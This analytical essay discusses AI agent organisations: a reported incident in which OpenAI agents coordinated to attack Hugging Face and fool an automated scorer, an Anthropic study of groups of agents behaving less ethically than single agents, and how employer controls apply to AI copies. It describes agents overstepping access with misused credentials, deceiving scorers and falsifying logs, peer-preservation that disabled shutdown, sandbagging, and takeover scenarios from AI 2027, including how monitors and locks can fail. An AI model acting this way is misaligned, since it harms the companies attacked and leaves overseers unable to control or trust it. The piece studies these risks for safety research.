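Very few agents refused on principle. One judged the activity on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using credentials it had no right to, but decided against deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Many more recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on, including one that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

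### What the investigators could not settle

OpenAI invited the investigators on site three times, for six days in all. It chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They admit that while drafting they kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

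Their evidence covers over 90% of the activity on the main board, in about 1,300 records that were often millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part of the records themselves and left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They couldn't experiment with the internal research model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

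The agreed questions left out whether this was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The incident therefore shows that agents can organise themselves in this way, but not how often they would do so.

### Anthropic's consultancy and software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study at Anthropic, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They asked whether copies of a model that behaves well alone still behave well when they work as an organisation. They define an organisation as agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, these agents had their organisation and goal from the start.

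Ten of the twelve tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and make more profit, which Countrywide Financial once did through discriminatory lending.

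The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager assigned work and programmers approved each other's code. One task was to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

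For comparison, a single copy did each task alone. In the consultancy tasks, its instructions listed the same roles and told it to imagine the discussion between them, so that job titles alone wouldn't explain any difference from the organisation. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For the software, the researchers measured views, costs, false stories and missed cases. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

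| Task | Business score, organisation minus single copy (Opus 4.1) | Ethics score, organisation minus single copy (Opus 4.1) | Ethics score, organisation minus single copy (Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single copies in all three settings. The ethics gap in the consultancy is very large, partly because single copies refused more often and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, about 78% of the gap remained. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from an organisation also rated those proposals lower, at 0.38 against 0.72, on a sample of 74.

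One explanation, based on reading the transcripts, is that when a manager splits up a task, each agent thinks about its own piece, and any concern the manager left out of the instructions tends to be lost. An agent that only projects revenue doesn't ask who the plan would harm. A single copy has to keep the whole problem in view, and in the consultancy tasks single copies always considered the ethics.

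The other explanation is that agents with good judgment failed to correct the rest. In the consultancy, the agents that objected did so by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that would spread as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the proposal without comment.

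Working around objectors can greatly reduce how often an organisation refuses a task. Suppose each copy refuses a dubious task 30% of the time, depending on its role and on chance. If five copies decide independently and the organisation goes ahead as long as one of them is willing, it refuses only 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400 tasks. Identical weights would make the refusals less independent, so the real figure would lie somewhere between that and 30%. The organisation would still do things that its members often wouldn't do alone, even if none of them had a hidden aim.

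The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task, where the newer model was more careful both alone and in a team. The organisations' business advantage also nearly disappeared wherever the ethics gap did, which suggests that much of what the graders had counted as effectiveness came from a willingness to propose harmful things. The researchers also chose problems in which misconduct helps the business, which made some trade-off between ethics and effectiveness likely.

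OpenAI's models showed no comparable gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and GPT-5-mini followed the organisation's instructions so poorly that single agents got better business results. The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents. Shen and colleagues claim only that good conduct fails to carry over from one copy to many in some realistic cases, and their evidence supports that.

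### Did the copies cover for one another?

None of the agents at OpenAI told a human what was going on, and a search of all the records found only three to six that considered doing so. Platformer calls this a "near-total aversion". Silence from so many agents is roughly what the single-actor view predicts.

However, the agents' silence doesn't show that they were protecting one another. Among the few that considered reporting, some decided that it wasn't their task, and others thought they had no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their worries to the board instead, as though it were the proper authority. The agents' deceptions also give little evidence that they were protecting one another from people. They were eager to mislead the automated scorer, and about 7% of the records contain small tests of ways to falsify the records, but the investigators found only rare and weak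 signs of agents trying to hide from people.

The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that analysed the records also seemed to cover for agents in a different way, often taking the side of the agent they were reading about. One copy's account of an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

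Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an analyst lied, although they doubt that they would have noticed. The bias does not show loyalty to copies either, because most of the attackers ran on a different OpenAI model, and a model that sympathises with whatever it reads would make the same mistake about anyone. Giving the same records to another developer's model would help to distinguish these explanations. But OpenBrain also relies on models to judge other models, so this bias would weaken its monitoring even if no monitor were disloyal.

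### A common task or a lasting drive

The sceptical view looks weakest on whether agents can coordinate. Over a thousand agents at OpenAI coordinated for days without a human manager, using only text. The scenario's copies pass each other vectors, but these agents wrote short, heavily abbreviated messages that other agents understood with surprising ease. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had a shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. Vector memory therefore isn't necessary for an organisation of this size, though it could still matter for 300,000 copies or for a plan that has to last for years.

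About 5% of the attackers ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and joined in much as the others did. Cooperation evidently doesn't require identical weights, though two models from one company may still be similar in many ways. The agents were also less uniform than the single-actor view implies. They needed rules about ownership, gave in to pressure, accidentally impersonated each other and quarrelled over shared files.

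The principal–agent view best fits the start of the affair. OpenAI rewarded a measurable result, and the agents pursued it by means that OpenAI couldn't easily see. Even so, according to OpenAI's August technical report, a security alert on 27 June led its staff to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. These events give little support to the capture view, because the agents tried to fool a scoring program and the investigators found no campaign to win over the people at OpenAI.

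It is harder to tell whether the group's aim came from the task or from something more lasting, but OpenAI's account describes an accidental experiment. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving notes for each other, at first to ask for a missing file. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that held these notes, which erased them. Two days later, newly started agents with none of the old notes set up new boards.

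The habit of organising came back almost at once after the notes were gone. If it had existed only in the shared memory, as the selection reading of AI 2027 holds, it should have returned slowly, if at all. The remaining explanations are that training put the habit in the weights, or that the situation produces it anew whenever agents with impossible tasks can contact each other.

Training could easily have contributed. OpenAI trained the internal research model for persistence and collaboration between agents in May and June, while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI also says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some training tasks. If agents that used the unauthorised board got better scores, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for such a board. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a feedback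 loop of misaligned behaviour.

A disposition to help other agents is much less than a drive to preserve the collective. Agent-4's collective wants to survive and grow whatever its current work, but nothing Wijk and colleagues describe requires such a drive. The agents protected their notes and access because these helped with the tasks, and many were ready to end their own runs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns behind the incident, which would explain how hundreds of agents came to share a goal they did not start with.

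### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly set test

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, sees the incident as a serious warning. Six months earlier, a typical documented case of cheating was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from that kind of cheating to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

Cotra expects that agents will probably be able, within about six months, to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside their developer. Such a group could weaken the systems meant to find it and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the group would come to control the development of later models, and eventually much more, because governments would also depend on those models. Agent-4 does something close to this in AI 2027. Cotra accepts that the agents in July hardly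 tried to hide from people, but she worries that they could have done so if they had needed to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

The less dramatic reading is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test that some of them couldn't pass honestly. OpenAI calls their actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluations. The programmer Simon Willison says the impossible tasks triggered the incident. A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes a description of the incident as a perfect example of an AI pursuing "task-success-based goals in unintended ways". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together. He told Fortune, for *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), that such collaboration is an industry trend, and his own company hosts message boards for agents.

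The deflationary reading explains the attackers' motives better, since nearly all of them wanted information about the scorer, but it doesn't make the incident harmless. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that a system can do severe damage without a hidden long-term plan, but doubts that this one incident tells us much about a takeover. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. The sacrifices are the strongest evidence for this view, because an agent that wanted only to pass its own test would not have made them. But a mild concern for other agents would be enough to explain them, and training for collaboration could produce that concern.

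Cotra's "more than halfway" is a judgment about a distance that has no unit of measurement. The number of cooperating agents grew from one to hundreds, but their aims changed much less. The agent that edited its test and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all trying to get a passing score. The events of July brought a takeover a good deal closer if it mainly requires scale and cooperation. But it may also require aims that outlast the task, and the evidence so far shows little movement towards those.

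Later events at OpenAI could be read either way. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. One group of agents had in effect passed resources on to another, as in one step of Cotra's story. But OpenAI linked that day's activity to another ExploitGym run, so the later agents probably had the same reason to want the material as the earlier ones.

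A developer could distinguish between the two readings by repeating the July conditions in a sealed environment, with tasks that can all be solved. If the aim came from the task, most agents should ignore the message board, and those that use it should stop once they have their answers. If the agents have a lasting drive to build up the group, they should keep working for it after every member has passed. The developer would also need to give impossible tasks to a model that had never trained with a message board or other agents. If that model forms the same kind of group, the situation would be enough to explain what happened in July. If it works alone, the habit probably came from training.

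## Which of an employer's means of control work on copies

An employer who learned that hundreds of her staff had broken into another company would probably dismiss some of them, be more lenient with those who talked, and bring in outside investigators. If copies are like staff, OpenBrain should be able to control Agent-4 by similar methods. Methods that depend only on who knows what and who can approve what have a better chance of working on copies than those that depend on the worker having something to lose.

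### Pay and promotion

A firm can pay for results because its staff want money, and the hope of promotion next year gives them a reason to behave well this year. Paying an AI is harder because the employer may not know what it wants or even what it can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse incentives for agents of this kind. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so the employer has to worry about capable agents that pretend to be weaker. In a simple case, such an agent will show what it can do only if

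reward for succeeding − reward for failing > value to the agent of hiding the ability

Suppose OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to explain how its own network works, and offers a reward worth 10 to Agent-4 for a clear explanation and 2 for an honest failure. Agent-4 will explain if hiding the knowledge is worth less than 8 to it. In the scenario, Agent-4 hides what it knows because it wants to use that knowledge to build Agent-5 for its own purposes, which is worth far more to it than any reward a company would normally offer for a report.

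Promotion carries a greater danger. OpenBrain in effect promotes Agent-4 from writing code to designing its successor, the job Agent-4 most wants. The prospect keeps Agent-4 on its best behaviour until it gets the job, as it would an ambitious employee. But the job lets Agent-4 design all its future replacements, a power that promotion doesn't normally give an employee.

OpenBrain could instead promise a model a later reward for behaving well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. An employee remembers what her employer promised and can sue if she doesn't get it, but a copy can't sue. The developer's power to alter copies makes them easier to control, but it also makes its promises less credible, because it could erase a copy's memory of the promise or retrain the model until it no longer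 wanted the reward.

### Dismissal

Dismissing someone removes her from the firm and frightens the people who remain. It deters misconduct if

chance of detection × loss from dismissal > gain from misconduct

An employee might gain $1,000 by faking her expenses, with a 5% chance of being caught. If losing her job would cost her $40,000, her expected loss is $2,000, so she will probably stay honest. A copy that doesn't mind shutdown loses nothing, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly lists dismissal and liability among the deterrents that don't apply to agents, whose identities are transient. Arbel and colleagues think the law will still need ways to hold AI agents themselves accountable, and they propose counting agents by their goals for that purpose.

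If the collective wants to survive, OpenBrain could threaten to retire the whole model. The threat is hard to believe because OpenBrain would lose every copy of its best researcher while its rival was two months behind. A firm that finds 20 thieves among 1,000 human employees can dismiss them and keep 98% of its staff.

Experiments with threats have given confusing results. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an attempt to give models a harmless extra goal to draw threats away from what matters. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, while some other models seemed inclined never to give in. If a model gives in regardless of the threat, the employer can't assume that it fears a particular loss. Threatening a model may also backfire. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*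 summarises earlier findings in which models with more autonomy turned to blackmail and espionage when faced with replacement.

Dismissal works better as a way to remove a copy, because a company can stop one at once and without a tribunal. But it has to know which copies it is running. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered AI agents running without approval, and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

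### Informers

Large conspiracies among people tend to leak, and authorities encourage this in price-fixing cases by offering leniency to the first company that confesses. Each member of the cartel then worries that another will confess first. This works much less well on copies of one model, which don't fear fines or hope for reduced sentences. If training gave them all the same hidden aim, none has a reason to confess. The informers in *AI 2027* all come from outside the Agent-4 collective. Agent-3 reports the effect of the noise, and a human leaks the memo.

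Using a different model as the informer may not be enough either. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models from American and Chinese developers, all of which acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Some made deliberate errors in their answers, and some disabled the process that would have shut the other model down. The protected models weren't necessarily copies of the ones protecting them, so loyalty to one's own weights can't be the whole explanation.

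Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suspecting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps a kind of AI solidarity. The difference matters to an employer because a model that dislikes causing harm might refuse to delete a colleague but still report one that was about to hurt somebody, whereas a model that felt solidarity would stay quiet. According to Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, the fictional company giving the instructions in the tests was called "OpenBrain", so a model that had read about AI 2027 in training might have recognised the name and continued the story.

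### Separate duties

Accountants have long insisted that the person who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it, so that theft requires two dishonest people. If each employee has an independent 5% chance of being willing to steal, both will be willing in about one case in 400. If the two are instead copies of one model with a 5% chance of being disloyal, and disloyalty comes from the weights they share, both will be willing in one case in 20, so requiring a second signature adds almost no protection.

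*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes how industry guides apply the rule to AI. In finance, for example, one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. The paper also cites a critic who points out that a human can't approve her own request, but agents can "by routing through each other".

An approver can also fail without colluding. Shen and colleagues found that well-behaved agents in their simulated organisations failed to correct the badly behaved ones. Requiring approval should therefore work better against one copy's accidental mistake than against a mistake or aim that all the copies share. It helps more if the approver runs on a different model or has different information.

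### Independent auditors

A company hires outside auditors because its own staff have reasons to overlook each other's faults. The same reasoning favours an AI auditor whose weights differ from those of the copies it audits, but it also matters whom the auditor reports to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested this in 5,757 trials with eight leading models from eight developers. Models that reported to the chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus depended on those earnings. A placebo involving an irrelevant measure had no such effect. The models often didn't identify the bonus as a conflict of interest. Telling them explicitly to disregard it worked better than general disclosure or reminders about other stakeholders.

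Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 for a company whose executives are eager for good news. If it behaved like these models, it would bias its findings towards what the executives hoped for, even if it had no sympathy for Agent-4. Having the auditor report to the Oversight Committee would help only slightly, because the company's leaders sit on it. A developer could have its auditor report to an outside body. The trials suggest that the developer should at least tell the auditor to ignore what the executives stand to gain.

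Auditors also need records that the audited party can't rewrite. According to *Who Can Say No?*, agents under evaluation in July 2026 falsified their own activity logs. A company repeats the Dutch directors' mistake if it lets its agents keep the only record of their work.

Copying makes a lie easier for an auditor to catch if many copies have to repeat it. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a monitor costing a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, with 1% of OpenBrain's computing power, could check about a tenth of Agent-4's work. It would have a 10% chance of seeing a lie told once, but about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once if 22 copies had to repeat it. A proven lie by one copy is also much stronger evidence against the others than one employee's lie is against her colleagues. Both advantages depend on the monitor being able to recognise the lie when it sees it.

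### The lock on the shared memory

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain uses several of these means together. After the 6–4 vote, the Oversight Committee doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately, because those who want to go faster still have a lot of influence. The committee locks the shared memory, so half a million copies have to message each other in English on Slack.

Locking the shared memory is an exercise of formal authority. On the principal–agent view, the committee can do this because it doesn't need to understand Agent-4's research to cut off access to where it is stored. On the single-actor view, the lock matters because shared memory is one of the two things that unite the copies. The other, their shared weights, remains, so every copy may still be misaligned, but the copies can no longer follow a common plan so easily.

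A reader objected that Agent-4 would have seen the vote coming and prevented the lock. Kokotajlo called this the best objection the team had received so far. He replied that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at office politics to win the vote. If it was good enough, events would follow the race ending, so the objection would make the slowdown ending less likely without undermining the whole scenario. He also hoped the committee would decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before Agent-4 heard. He thought an earlier escape attempt would have been extremely risky for Agent-4.

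The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and that somebody would have to plan, write and test the lock on a network that Agent-4 guarded. That is hard to rebut, because OpenBrain had already put Agent-4 in charge of security, and a human company wouldn't ask its head of security to arrange his own suspension. The lock would be much more believable if OpenBrain had built and tested it before Agent-4 took over security, and had kept it under the control of people outside Agent-4's reach.

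Agent-4 becomes more cautious after the lock, but it is stuck with its old lies. Many copies have to invent new ones to keep the deception going, and they have no shared memory where they can agree on them. The safety team finds the lies with weaker models, which are fast enough to read everything on Slack, and then trains a better lie detector on those lies. The company had ignored its earlier detectors because they raised too many false alarms.

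OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five and reduces groupthink. On the capture view, this is a sensible remedy for an overseer who has absorbed the company's outlook, because the newcomers have neither defended nor approved Agent-4.

### Questioning copies apart

The researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that their techniques are too complicated for humans, but they contradict each other about the details. Isolated copies can easily give the same simple excuse without being able to invent the same detailed false story. Detectives question suspects separately for the same reason.

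Suppose the researchers ask ten detailed questions. Two honest copies, both reporting what happened, might give the same answer to each question 95% of the time. Two lying copies might match 60% of the time, which is high because identical weights make them invent similar things. The chance of matching on all ten questions is

- honest copies: 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%
- lying copies: 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%

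These invented figures illustrate why long questioning can expose a lie told by copies that think very much alike. Shared weights would keep the lie hidden only if the copies' answers matched almost perfectly on every detail.

The 95% is open to question, because today's models sometimes give different explanations of the same behaviour when they have nothing to hide, and frozen versions from different weeks may have seen different research. Contradictions alone might therefore mean that the copies are unreliable rather than plotting. OpenBrain's case is stronger because the investigation also finds that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret neural networks, in a form people could follow, and was hiding the results.

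This evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that most people would have needed far less. The principal–agent view can explain why the evidence took so long to find, but the capture view better explains why the leaders needed so much.

### Powers that no employer has over people

A developer investigating an AI can question a frozen copy saved before the AI knew about the investigation, which has no real counterpart in a human firm. The developer can run the same copy on the same case many times, changing one fact at a time, and can erase what a copy has learned about the test. It can also look for signs of deception inside the network, but the tools for this are unreliable, and in the scenario only Agent-4 understands networks well enough to do it properly.

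These powers let the developer learn more about its copies than any employer could about her staff, but a rerun is informative only if the copy can't tell the test from real work. Erasing memory destroys useful experience along with the bad, and no copy can build a reputation it would hate to lose. As with pay, a developer that uses these powers freely gives its copies little reason to trust any offer it makes.

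Making a model readable slows research the most. After Agent-4, OpenBrain trains Safer-1, which has no vector memory and has to reason in English. Separate copies of it make a plan, explain it and carry it out. This separation of duties is more effective than it would have been with Agent-4, because the copies can communicate only in text that people and other models can check. But Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent and recovers it only after the President forces the other American AI companies to sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain also still depends on Agent-4, the model it suspects, to help train Safer-1, because people working alone would be too slow.

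Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training mostly resembled Agent-4's. OpenBrain uses it anyway because people can generally follow its reasoning and would notice a serious plot. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' argument that delegating particular kinds of work can make sense even when the agent's values differ a good deal from the principal's.

Readable reasoning then helps the researchers with alignment itself. They train many models, read each one's reasoning to see how it went wrong, and try another method until they reach Safer-2, which AI 2027 presents as aligned. This is like a firm hiring a whole workforce, reading its diaries, dismissing everyone and hiring again. OpenBrain avoids training the reasoning to look nice, because that could teach a model to write nice-looking reasoning whatever its aims. But choosing models by their reasoning also favours those that look aligned,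 whether or not they are, though less strongly than training on the reasoning would. AI 2027 gives little reason to be sure that Safer-2 is aligned and not just the first model to seem so.

### Rivals that expose or accommodate each other

A firm with two sales teams can learn about each from the other, since each gains when the other's mistakes come to light. Bergemann and colleagues describe a version for AI agents, in which linking their rewards makes them compete. Linked rewards should have little effect on copies of one model that share an aim. Models from different developers are more promising as rivals, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a story about such models.

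In AI 2027, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent gives the stolen model to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, could have reported Agent-4 to the humans at DeepCent but joins forces with it instead. AI 2027 compares this to a corporate merger.

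After a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and points out whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous.

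The government still orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, because it won't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned". In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders demanded far stronger proof. They also had nothing comparable to switch to, whereas the government in this story can move OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3. A rival AI may therefore help more by being able to replace Agent-4 than by giving evidence about it. The lack of a replacement also matters when Agent-4 offers itself to other governments. More than a dozen accept, and those without a good AI of their own have the most to lose by refusing.

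The rival AIs eventually make a deal anyway. Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor gain influence over weapons in several countries, then offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3, which had exposed Agent-4, accepts because war would be worse for the people it serves. It still tells the White House about the deal, while the other two hide it from the governments that host them.

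Deep-1 doesn't expose Agent-4 because it expects to gain more by staying silent. Suppose an AI would earn a reward worth 1 for exposing a rival, but staying silent would give it a one-in-ten chance of a share in power worth 100. Silence is then worth 10, so the reward won't persuade it to expose the rival. An AI that didn't want power would place no value on that chance and would expose the rival for the reward, or even without one. Linked rewards can make agents compete for the rewards, but they can't stop agents from cooperating to get something they want more.

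The story can't settle how real AIs would behave. Its author says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. In a comment on the story, Kokotajlo accepts as a flaw of the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when the humans shut it down. The evidence about current models slightly favors accommodation. Models protected other models in the peer-preservation tests, and a second OpenAI model joined the attack on Hugging Face much as the first did. But the models had little to gain by exposing each other in either case.

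### Tests on present systems

Developers could test each of these means now. The most useful experiments would compare copies of one model with copies of another and plant faults in the work, so that the researchers know the right answer.

| Means | What to compare | What would suggest that it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A model deliberately trained to hold back, with and without a reward for doing better | The reward brings out the hidden ability |
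| Dismissal | Threats to stop one copy, to retire the whole model and to do something pointless | The response depends on what the model would lose |
| Informers | How often a copy reports misconduct by an identical copy, by another developer's model and by a person | It reports all three about equally often |
| Separate duties | How many planted faults an identical copy catches, and how many another developer's model catches | The identical copy catches nearly as many |
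| Auditors | Verdicts on the same evidence when the auditor answers to the executives and when it answers to an outside body | The verdict stays the same |
| Separate questioning | Isolated copies of a model trained to hide a known fact, and isolated copies of an honest one | The hiding copies contradict each other much more often |
| Rivalry | Two developers' models checking each other, when one has a planted fault and when both have | They keep reporting faults when both have something to hide |

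Separate questioning should be tested first, because the slowdown ending relies on it and nobody can interpret a contradiction between copies without knowing how often honest copies contradict each other. Repeating the peer-preservation tests under a different company name would also take little effort.

Success on present models would be weak evidence about Agent-4, which is more capable and can recognise many tests. Failure would be more informative, because if identical copies already miss the same planted faults, a developer shouldn't expect approval from a second copy of a stronger model to protect the developer.
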